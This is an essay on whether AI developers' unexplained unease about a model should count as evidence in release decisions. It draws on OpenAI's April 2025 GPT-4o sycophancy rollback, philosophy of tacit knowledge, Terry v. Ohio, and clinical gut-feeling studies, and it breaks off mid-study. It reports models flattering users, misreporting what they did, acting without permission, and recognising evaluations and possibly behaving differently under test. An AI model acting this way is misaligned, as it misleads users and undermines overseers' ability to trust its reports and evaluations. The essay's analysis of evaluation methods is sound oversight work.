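# Should developers' informal unease count as evidence in AI risk decisions?

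## What the question is, and the release decision that raised it

Before an AI company releases a model, it runs formal evaluations, which are tests with a fixed procedure and a recorded score or verdict. Its staff also use the model outside these tests, and some occasionally feel informal unease, a sense that something is wrong with the model before they can state a finding or give a reason. Whoever makes the release decision (whether to deploy the model, hold it back or restrict it) then has to judge whether the unease is evidence of a danger that the evaluations missed. Hospitals face a similar problem when a nurse worries about a patient whose readings look normal. Medical researchers have measured how often such worry turns out to be right, but AI companies have much less data on their staff's unease.

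The question became a public one in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite the doubts of some of its own testers. It withdrew the update within days and published a long account of how it had decided to release it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) first explains how the company updates a model. Engineers fine-tune an existing model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In that second step, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened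 its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by flattering or agreeing with people when it could give them a better answer.

OpenAI reviewed the finished candidate in four ways:

- Offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness.
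- Hands-on testing, in which experienced staff talk freely with the model to get a feel for how it behaves. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, but they also use their own taste and judgement.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, and with high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress over time.
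- A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company looks at their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the selection and testing. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The only warning came from hands-on testing, where some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

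By its own account, OpenAI had to choose between launching an update with good scores and happy users and withholding it solely because of its testers' subjective flags. It began the launch on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. OpenAI said the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

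OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". It wrote that the testers' impressions had hinted at something important and had picked up a blind spot in its other measures. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a launch, and to stop launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, to add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. These commitments are substantive, but they don't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides whether the objection is good enough. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first explanation thin, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was that it had trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over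 the vibe checks.

That reading may be right, but accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company had been discussing the risk for some time, yet some testers were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true, because a Slack channel is not a formal flag in a launch review, and a complaint about over-the-top language is also a complaint about tone.

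Still, it matters which account is closer to the truth. In OpenAI's version, the testers sensed a real fault but misdescribed it. A manager who took their words literally might have toned down the model's style and shipped it anyway. In the newspaper's version, the testers more or less knew what was wrong, and the company gave its metrics more weight than their stated objection. That would be an ordinary failure to listen to staff, and we would learn little from it about the evidential value of feelings that people cannot yet explain.

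### What unease is not

Employees also raise other kinds of objections to a release decision, which a decision-maker should handle differently from unease.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited two areas in which the model had got worse than its predecessor. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Other people can rerun the tests behind documented findings like these, argue about the scoring, or check whether a fix worked, so taking the findings seriously doesn't require a theory of intuition.

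People can agree completely about how a model behaves and still object to it on moral grounds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that around 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over whether Replika, an app for creating AI companions, should have access to the company's technology. Some thought it too risky, while others held that adults should be free to do as they wanted. No evaluation can settle whether adults should have that freedom. But in the same episode, testing turned one worry into a finding. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was alarmed that vulnerable people were trusting the model, so she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance.

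General fear about AI is different from unease about a particular model. In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that employees of both companies regarded their unreleased models as too powerful to release safely. They may well be right, but a fear that applies equally to every powerful model doesn't help distinguish this month's candidate from last month's. Some of those employees presumably also sense that one model is off in a way that related models are not, and only that sense counts as unease about a model. Separating it from general fear takes some questioning, since the person may not have done so.

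### How a model can pass its evaluations and still be dangerous

Formal evaluations miss things in at least three ways, so developers' unease is not necessarily redundant. Using a model freely helps more with some of these failures than with others.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy in April 2025. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, but the work had not reached OpenAI's launch process. Something similar happened more recently with a model that OpenAI had trained to work on tasks for long stretches. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company saw new failures during limited internal use that its existing pre-deployment evaluations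 had not caught. It paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had seen. In both cases, the problem was noticed in use before there was a test for it. Evaluations cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought of and found time to measure, so people who use a model in ways the evaluations don't cover can learn something from doing so.

A test can also stop telling models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark (a standard test with a public score) saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest that anyone has observed. They measure this by taking the gap between the best model and the fifth best, dividing it by the standard error of that gap, and feeding the result into a simple formula:

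*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. For example, the best model might score 95% and the fifth best 93% on a test of 1,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, here about 32, to keep very large tests from dominating. The standard error is then about 6 percentage points, which gives an *R* of about a third and an index of 0.89, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth model scored 85%, the index would fall to about 0.16. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 were private.

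The same researchers point out that saturation is not bad in itself. If the test is valid, top models may all score near the maximum because they have mastered the task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated test can still be useful as a coarse filter, though it becomes unreliable for ranking the best systems. But a company can cite a test for dangerous abilities as reassurance only while its models fail it. Once they all pass, a high score cannot show whether a new model is slightly or far more capable than the last one. Anthropic has had this problem with tests of whether its models could automate AI research. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) records that the company still rated that risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Earlier in the year, the company had relied on a survey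 of 16 of its own staff for the same judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined that survey critically.

The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking in various wordings which kind each one was. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

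This is what models recognise when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what they notice unprompted. It doesn't show that models act on that recognition, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers raised or lowered a model's awareness of being tested. Safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. Models that mention being in a test often behave more safely, but in some openly available reasoning models, adding or deleting such remarks changed the answers only slightly or not at all. Based on eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

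Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The objection seems strong. The assessments exist to catch dangerous models, and their average reliability across mostly well-behaved models is little guide to how far to trust a good result from a model that is hiding misalignment.

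Hands-on testing probably avoids this problem only partly. A tester who types strange probes into a chat window may also look like a test to the model. An engineer who spends a week getting real work out of the model probably looks much less like one, so where somebody's unease arose may matter as much as how senior they are. It is also unclear how much hands-on use helps when tests are saturated. People who use two models every day might notice a difference that identical scores don't show, or they might just prefer one model's manner.

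### Counting hits and false alarms

Unease could catch problems that evaluations miss, but this doesn't show that it does, or how often. We need four quantities to say anything definite, and an invented example is enough to define them.

Suppose a company prepares 100 updates over several years. All of them pass their formal evaluations, but five have a serious fault. Before each launch the company writes down whether its testers report unease, and years later it compares the notes with what happened.

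| | Serious fault | No serious fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers report unease | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Testers report nothing | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The base rate is how often the danger is present before anyone takes unease into account, here 5 in 100 updates, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers for which someone reports unease, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. A false alarm is a report of unease when the danger is absent, which happens in 19 cases, or 20% of the sound updates. The likelihood ratio is the rate of reported unease when the danger is present divided by the rate when it is absent, here 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

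A manager can use these numbers to calculate how likely a serious fault is after a tester reports unease. The odds start at 1 to 19, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Unease therefore nearly triples the probability of a serious fault, but about six in seven reports are false alarms. Silence lowers the probability from 5% to about 2.6%. Whether 14% is enough to justify a delay depends on the consequences of delaying and how bad the fault could be. The result also depends on the base rate. If half the updates were faulty, the same testers' unease would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

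The likelihood ratio matters more than sensitivity alone, because a tester can reach 100% sensitivity by objecting to every update. That tester catches all five faulty updates but also objects to all 95 sound ones, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and their objection doesn't change the odds that an update is faulty. General fear, however well-founded, is a poor guide to a particular release for the same reason.

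Evaluations also have likelihood ratios, and OpenAI's A/B test probably had a poor one. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up clicks, then tested it partly by checking whether users gave it a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a good update and a sycophantic one would both be expected to do well. A good result should therefore have done little to reassure anyone who suspected the update was sycophantic.

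The GPT-4o case provides one entry for the table, in the top left-hand cell. OpenAI had made a series of major updates to the model since May 2024, but it doesn't report how often testers felt that one of the others was off when it was fine. There may also have been a miss. The version OpenAI returned to, known internally as GG and released in late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said as much of "the last couple of" updates. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions any unease about GG before its release, though testers may have had some that nobody reported. People remember the GPT-4o case because the testers turned out to be right, so it is a poor basis for estimating how reliable such unease is.

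### What a decision-maker needs to know

The first question is whether a feeling can be evidence for anyone besides the person who has it. Experienced people have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words, so a manager who hears "it feels off" gets the conclusion without the grounds. If the feeling can in principle be evidence for others, the next question is how reliable it is. Medicine has the best counts of hits and false alarms for hunches, and research on expert intuition identifies the conditions under which practice makes a hunch worth trusting. A decision-maker then has to ask whether AI developers work under those conditions and how accurate their impressions of their own models have been.

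Even reliable unease is of no use if it never reaches the person deciding, or arrives in a form that nobody can examine. Near-miss reporting systems and whistleblower laws have long had to set a standard for concerns that the reporter cannot prove, and their rules show what a company could reasonably ask of a worried employee before it listens. The company then needs a way to question that employee without suggesting an answer, and a way to survey a team without letting one outspoken member determine the result. It needs both before it can decide how much the unease should change its estimate of the risk, and whether that estimate justifies another week of testing, a restricted release, or no response.

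## Whether a feeling its holder cannot explain is evidence for anyone else

People use the word "evidence" in two senses. In the probabilistic sense, a fact is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more likely, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1. A ringing smoke alarm is evidence of fire in this sense, and people accept it without an explanation. In the other sense, evidence is a reason that someone can state and defend, such as "the wiring behind that socket is scorched". Other people can inspect the socket, or point out that the scorch marks are older than the last repair.

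Unease can be evidence in the probabilistic sense even when the person who feels it cannot give a reason for it. A caretaker's unease about a building can justify a higher estimate of the chance of fire, even if the caretaker has no idea what caused the unease. A listener can then judge the unease only by how well such feelings have matched fires in the past.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known account of how someone can know a thing without being able to explain it. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among thousands but may not be able to say how. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each wobble along a curve that depends on the speed, but few cyclists could state the rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride. Polanyi's explanation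 was that a skilled person attends *from* many small cues *to* the thing they add up to. Because the person isn't focusing on the cues themselves, they may have nothing to report about them.

He also cited an experiment on a reaction close to unease. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary (1949) gave people electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables, then flashed the syllables too briefly to read reliably. Even when people named the wrong syllable, they tended to sweat more if the one shown had been paired with a shock. Psychologists later argued over how much of this effect came from the way the experiment limited people's answers.

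Tacit knowledge can sometimes be communicated, however, if its holder has a suitable way to express it. Polanyi noted that a witness who cannot describe a face can often rebuild it from a police collection of pictures of noses and mouths.

Polanyi's examples show that being unable to explain a feeling is a poor reason to dismiss it, but they don't show that the feeling is trustworthy. A person who recoils from a stranger out of prejudice may be just as unable to explain the reaction as a person who has noticed something real.

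### Reliability without reasons

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a belief can be justified if its holder cannot give a reason for it. Alvin Goldman thought it could. The simplest form of his theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer does not know that the process is reliable or how it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as one that yields mostly true beliefs.

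The standard example of knowledge its holder cannot explain is the chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex quickly and accurately, supposedly without knowing how. *Lecture Supplement on Alvin Goldman's "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge"* lists chicken-sexers with infants and some animals as creatures that, on Goldman's account, can know things without being able to justify them. In practice, the skill could be explained once someone worked out what to say. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) wrote brief instructions with a veteran sexer's help, and novices who read them could classify photographs of chicks about as well as experts.

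Laurence BonJour replied with the case of a clairvoyant called Norman. *Spectrum Epistemology*, a thesis on the dispute, describes Norman as forming a belief through clairvoyance, with no evidence for or against either the belief or his own power. In BonJour's version, the belief is that the President is in New York. The belief is true and the power is reliable, so simple reliabilism counts Norman as justified. BonJour thought this plainly wrong because, from Norman's perspective, the belief has no source, and he is irresponsible to accept it.

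Zalabardo disputes that verdict in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, arguing that BonJour's case against views like Goldman's depends on a highly questionable idea of what it is to be rational and responsible in one's beliefs. But in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, BonJour allows that such views may offer conceptions of knowledge or justification. He insists only that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion", meaning that it depends on what the person can tell from their own point of view. One can agree with that and still think that Norman's beliefs would be very useful to the Secret Service, if it knew how often he was right.

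Apart from the strangeness of clairvoyance, the chicken-sexer and Norman also differ in that nobody has checked whether Norman's beliefs are reliable. Hatcheries soon find out whether the chicks were sorted correctly, so the sexer and the employer both know that the sexer's method works. This difference is probably much of why each example is persuasive.

### What a track record gives the listener

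Robert Brandom's *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* describes an archaeologist who can tell Toltec potsherds from Aztec ones by looking, but doesn't trust her eye and insists on laboratory tests before she commits herself. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right, so they can rely on them before the tests come back, even though she won't. On Brandom's account, to call somebody reliable is to endorse an inference from "she thinks it's Toltec" to "it's Toltec", and the listener is the one who makes that inference.

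A track record resolves much of the difficulty about unexplained feelings. The archaeologist may be unable to explain her impression, but her colleagues can cite her record as their reason for relying on it. They can defend that record or find errors in it, and a third person can check it.

Lerner (2006), in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches*, retells a story from Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* in which nobody had the record available. In 1983 the Getty Museum in California had the chance to buy a marble statue said to date from the sixth century BC. After months of tests, a geologist judged it authentic. Three experts in antiquities then saw it and said, in various ways, that it didn't look right, but the museum bought it anyway. Lerner writes that the statue turned out within months to be a forgery, though the museum was less sure and for years labelled it as either ancient Greek or a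 modern fake.

Suppose one of those experts had earlier examined 200 pieces, and laboratories later settled which were forgeries. Forty were, and 30 of these had felt wrong to her. So had 16 of the 160 genuine pieces. Her feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 75% divided by 10%, or 7.5. If a fifth of the pieces that reach the museum are forgeries, the odds that a piece is forged are 1 to 4 before she speaks. Her feeling that it is wrong raises them to 7.5 to 4, a probability of about 65%, whether or not she can explain the feeling.

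Now suppose that the museum has no record, and thinks it equally likely that she is this good or that her feelings are noise, arising for 20% of pieces whether or not they are forged. The chance of a bad feeling is then 47.5% for a forgery and 15% for a genuine piece. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.2 and the probability of forgery to 44%. Her feeling is much weaker evidence when the museum doesn't know her record, but it is still evidence. The museum would do worse to assume that she was good just because she was senior.

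A track record also supports someone's judgement only on cases like those in the record. In Goldman's example, a driver recognises barns reliably until he enters a district full of painted barn fronts. His judgements there are unreliable, even though his eyesight hasn't changed. Similarly, the museum's expert may have earned her record on marble and be no better than anyone else with bronze.

### Taking someone's word for it

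A listener who has no record to consult still has the speaker's word, and philosophers disagree about when that is enough reason to believe the speaker. Elizabeth Fricker holds that the listener needs positive grounds for thinking the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge hold that the listener may accept what the speaker says unless there is a reason to doubt it.

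The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the main arguments over whether we need grounds for believing what others tell us. Those who think we do point out that speakers can deceive, and that a person who believes whatever a stranger tells them seems gullible. Their opponents reply that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to show that it is generally reliable, and that young children learn from adults long before they could assess anyone's credentials. Coady also argues that we learn what other people's words mean by matching them to the situations in which people use them, so we could not interpret a community whose reports were mostly false.

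The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that a standard assertion expresses full belief and carries no hedge such as "I am pretty sure". A person who says only "I feel uneasy about it" has not asserted that anything is wrong. Default trust therefore entitles the hearer to believe that the person feels uneasy, but not that there is a fault. To infer a fault, the hearer needs some idea of how often such unease and real faults occur together.

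Fricker's opponents could reply that people often drop the hedge and just say "there's something wrong with it". The hearer will naturally ask how they know, and if they can't answer, a hearer who started from trust has at least some reason to hesitate. So the two camps disagree less about unease than about ordinary testimony. Both can take the person's word about the feeling but need something more before treating it as a guide to anything else.

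### What an emotion can tell you

Unease is an emotion as well as a report, and according to the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, we often judge a thing by asking ourselves how we feel about it. But the feeling may have come from something else. In a 1983 study, they telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied when it was raining, unless the interviewer had first drawn attention to the weather, which apparently led them to discount their low mood. Yap and colleagues (2017) cast doubt on this well-known result when they ran nine tests of the idea and found little sign that mood reliably shifts such ratings. Still, people may mistake the source of a feeling, so a listener has a practical reason to ask what else might be making somebody uneasy.

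Philosophers have mostly asked whether an emotion can justify a belief. Tappolet argues that emotions are perceptions of value. On this view, fear presents a dog as dangerous in something like the way sight presents it as brown, and we may believe what fear presents unless we have grounds for doubt. An obvious objection is that we ask people to justify their fears but never to justify seeing brown. Milona (2024) calls this the normative assessability challenge and describes two replies. Defenders can say, as Tappolet does, that emotions are a special kind of perception that people can be asked to justify, or they can make the weaker claim that emotions only resemble perceptions.

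Michael Brady thinks the perceptual view mistakes what emotions are for. A review of his book *Emotional Insight* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his alternative with a man who is afraid of a lion. The fear keeps the man's attention on the lion, and he notices its claws and teeth, which are his evidence that it is dangerous. The fear prompts him to look for reasons but is not one of them. Until he finishes looking, it can serve as what Brady calls a proxy reason, though sometimes he finds nothing because the fear was mistaken. Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, objects that Brady's side overlooks the difference between the reasons that exist and the reasons a person has. Even if the claws are what makes the lion dangerous, the fear may still give the man a reason of his own.

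Brady seems right that the frightened man would be arguing in a circle if he defended his fear by citing it, but a bystander can cite that fear without circularity. If experienced guides go pale more often when lions are near, a pale guide is evidence of lions in the probabilistic sense, whether or not the guide can defend the fear. If the guide searches for a reason and finds none, the bystander should be less confident that lions are near, but need not conclude that all is well, because if Polanyi is right, people can respond to cues they can't retrieve. The bystander's confidence should fall a lot if the cue would have been easy to find, and much less otherwise.

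### Why the courts refuse hunches

American constitutional law takes a much harder line. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In October 1963, Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, noticed two men on a street corner. He had been a policeman for 39 years and had patrolled the area for 30, but he couldn't say exactly what had drawn his eye. "They didn't look right to me at the time," he testified. He watched from a shop entrance as they took turns walking past a store window and peering in. They made about a dozen trips, conferring after each one. After about ten minutes he followed them, asked their names and, when they mumbled a reply, patted them down. He found revolvers on two of the three men he searched.

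The Court upheld the search, but because of the pacing and peering. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that an officer who seizes and searches someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the intrusion. Accepting less, he wrote, would invite intrusions based on "inarticulate hunches".

Warren wrote in his opinion that a judge must be able to review what the officer did by an objective standard. The officer's good faith is not enough, since people would otherwise be secure only at the discretion of the police. Warren also acknowledged complaints from minority groups, Black Americans in particular, of wholesale harassment by some police. A judge who hears only that a man looked wrong cannot tell whether the officer acted from experience or prejudice. Some lawyers had called a pat-down a petty indignity, but Warren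 replied that it was a serious intrusion that could frighten and humiliate the person searched.

All three concerns would remain even if hunches were fairly accurate. But Lerner, whose article is a long attack on the decision, suspects that Warren thought hunches worthless as information, partly because Warren put the word in quotation marks. The quotation marks are thin evidence, since Warren let an officer's experience count in interpreting facts, and his stated arguments are about what a court can check and what a citizen should have to tolerate.

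### Lerner's defence of the hunch

Lerner points out that the case began with the kind of hunch the Court disparaged. Most people would not have noticed the two men at all. Anybody could have seen that they were up to something after watching them for ten minutes, as McFadden did, but it was impressive that he picked them out beforehand.

He also accuses the courts of a double standard. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor removed a potential juror because he disliked the man's hair, moustache and beard. A Missouri court called this a legitimate "hunch", and the Supreme Court let it stand. Judges have written admiringly of their own hunches, and appeal courts defer to a trial judge's impression of whether a witness is lying. "It's not that courts distrust hunches: they just distrust cops," Lerner writes. He has a point, but the situations aren't quite alike. A rejected juror is only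 sent home. A judge's impression of a witness can have far graver consequences, but the judge forms it in public, after hearing lawyers on both sides.

His more damaging argument is that the rule changes what officers say but has little effect on what they do. An officer with a strong hunch acts on it, then justifies the stop at a hearing months later by citing a bulge or a furtive gesture. Officers who admit to the hunch fare worse. One in Vermont stopped an unfamiliar car on a deserted road at three in the morning, and the thieves inside fled. Under cross-examination he agreed that he had acted on a hunch, "if that's the way you want to put it", and the court ruled against the stop. People who are required to give reasons can therefore end up giving ones that had nothing to do with their decision.

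Lerner also uses invented figures to show that a hunch may be more informative to an officer than an "objective" fact. Suppose that 10 drivers in 10,000 are trafficking drugs, and that 80% of traffickers use a car air freshener to mask the smell, against 5% of everyone else. About 508 cars have fresheners, and eight of them, or about 1.6%, belong to traffickers. Now suppose that an officer's bad feelings about drivers are right only 1% of the time. If a driver who gives the officer a bad feeling also has a freshener, the probability that the driver is trafficking rises to 14%. If the feelings are right 5% of the time, it rises to 46%. As Lerner notes, the calculation assumes that the feeling and the freshener are independent. If the freshener caused the feeling, the calculation counts it twice, and an officer who cannot explain the feeling may not be able to rule that out.

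Lerner would rather judge officers by results. If one officer stops a hundred people and ninety turn out to be drug dealers, while another stops ten for well-stated reasons and catches two, he doesn't see why the law should prefer the second. *Reasonable Suspicion and the Exclusionary Rule*, a reply on a law blog, says this would replace the facts an officer must have before a stop with an assessment of the officer's conduct afterwards, and argues that he misses the critical reason for the existing rule.

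The proposal needs figures that hardly anyone has. Lerner concedes that nobody knows how accurate police hunches are, or how many innocent shoppers had not looked right to McFadden over the years. Courts mostly see the hunches that uncovered something, because people rarely sue when a stop finds nothing. Even a perfect success rate would not rule out bias. In a footnote, Lerner imagines an officer who correctly spots thirty traffickers, twenty white and ten Black, and stops only the Black ones. LibreTexts' *Reasonable Suspicion* reports the opposite complaint from other critics, that the rule already lets police stop almost anyone, particularly in high-crime neighbourhoods.

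### Looking further and imposing a cost

Lerner and the Court disagree less about what McFadden did that afternoon than their language suggests. McFadden's hunch led him to stand in a doorway and watch, and the Court never asked him to justify that. Even Terry's lawyers accepted that police may investigate suspicious circumstances before they have grounds for an arrest. The Court did require him to state facts that justified taking hold of a man and searching him, but by then he had gathered those facts by watching.

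Lerner's own test for a reasonable search fits this pattern. He proposes that a search is reasonable when

*P*(*s*) × *B* > *C*

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that the search succeeds, *B* the social benefit of preventing or detecting the crime, and *C* the cost of the intrusion. Dividing by *B* gives *P*(*s*) > *C*/*B*, so a weak signal can justify a cheap response to a grave danger. Lerner thinks that an experienced officer's bare hunch about a bomb might justify holding an airline passenger for a minute of questions.

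The formula would also let a sufficiently accurate hunch justify a search with no stated reason, and the Court's objection to that still has force. A man accused of peering into a shop window two dozen times can say that he was waiting for a friend, or that it was somebody else, but he has no reply to an officer who says only that he didn't look right. When acting on a hunch burdens other people, they have a claim to reasons they can contest, and a good average success rate doesn't fully meet that claim. The claim is much weaker when the burden falls on the person with the hunch, or on somebody who has agreed to act on it.

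Looking further can do harm, though. Someone the police follow every week has a grievance even if nobody ever searches them. Selective watching can also make a prejudice look like skill, because officers find offences where they look and learn nothing about the people they ignored. A hunch can justify a look without further explanation, but somebody should record where people look and how often they find nothing.

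## How well clinical gut feeling and worry predict serious illness

Medicine has better records of hunches than policing does. Researchers have asked doctors and nurses to note when they feel something is wrong with a patient, then checked which patients became seriously ill. Several of these studies report both hits and false alarms, so we can calculate likelihood ratios, although some of the counts are very small.

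### Children whose doctors thought they were not seriously ill

A study in Flanders, Belgium, comes closest to the position of a manager who has good test results and an uneasy colleague. In 2004, GPs and community paediatricians there filled in a form about each of 3,890 children who came to them with an acute illness. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) uses these forms to compare two judgements each doctor made at the end of the visit, before any further test results arrived. One was a "clinical impression" of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history, appearance and examination. The other was a gut feeling, which the researchers defined as an intuitive sense that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why.

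A panel that had not seen the doctors' answers later used hospital records to decide which children had a serious infection, meaning one that put them in hospital for at least 24 hours. Twenty-one children did, and 12 of them had pneumonia.

Because the doctors gave both judgements, the researchers could look separately at the 3,369 children whose clinical impression was reassuring. If gut feeling predicted serious illness in these children, it reflected something the clinical impression had missed.

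| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| Doctor had none | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection, a sensitivity of 33%. They also had one about 44 of the 3,363 others, a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Overall, 6 of the 3,369 children, or about 0.18%, had a serious infection. The probability was 4.3% (2 in 46) when doctors had a gut feeling and 0.12% when they did not.

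A likelihood ratio of 25 is very high, but serious infections were so rare that there were 22 false alarms for every real case. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the doctor does next. Van den Bruel and colleagues warn that there could be large numbers of unnecessary emergency visits if doctors, at least inexperienced ones, sent a child to hospital every time they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. They suggest that the doctor should instead examine the child fully, seek advice from a more experienced colleague, and tell the parents carefully what to watch for. Forty-four extra examinations among more than 3,000 children seem worthwhile for a chance to catch two serious infections.

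The main weakness is that the sensitivity is based on only six seriously ill children, and doctors felt uneasy about two of them. The likelihood ratio of 25 would have been about 13 if they had felt uneasy about one, and about 38 if they had felt uneasy about three. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Even a ratio of 7.9 would make unease useful evidence, but the estimate of 25 is imprecise.

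Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and hospital tests may then have found infections that would otherwise have cleared up unnoticed. The researchers think this mattered little, because the ratio was similar among all 3,890 children (22.4) and among those whose first assessment was reassuring. They describe the second group as not initially referred, but that cannot be quite right. Only nine of the 21 seriously ill children went home without a referral, and doctors had already judged four of those nine to be seriously ill, so at most five of the six in the table can have gone home without one.

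Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with four of the nine children who went home, but did not refer them. One of the four had pneumonia that the doctor took for an asthma attack, and two more had pneumonia that looked like a viral illness.

Senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors. With each additional year since qualifying, doctors were also about 5% less likely to report a gut feeling separate from their assessment. The researchers attribute this to doctors gradually learning to notice the cues behind a gut feeling and include them in the ordinary assessment.

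### Two studies with weaker results

A much larger study in England was less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children who had seen a GP or nurse practitioner about a cough and respiratory infection. The clinician's form listed symptoms and examination findings and ended with the yes-or-no item "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". Clinicians answered yes for 1,706 children (20%).

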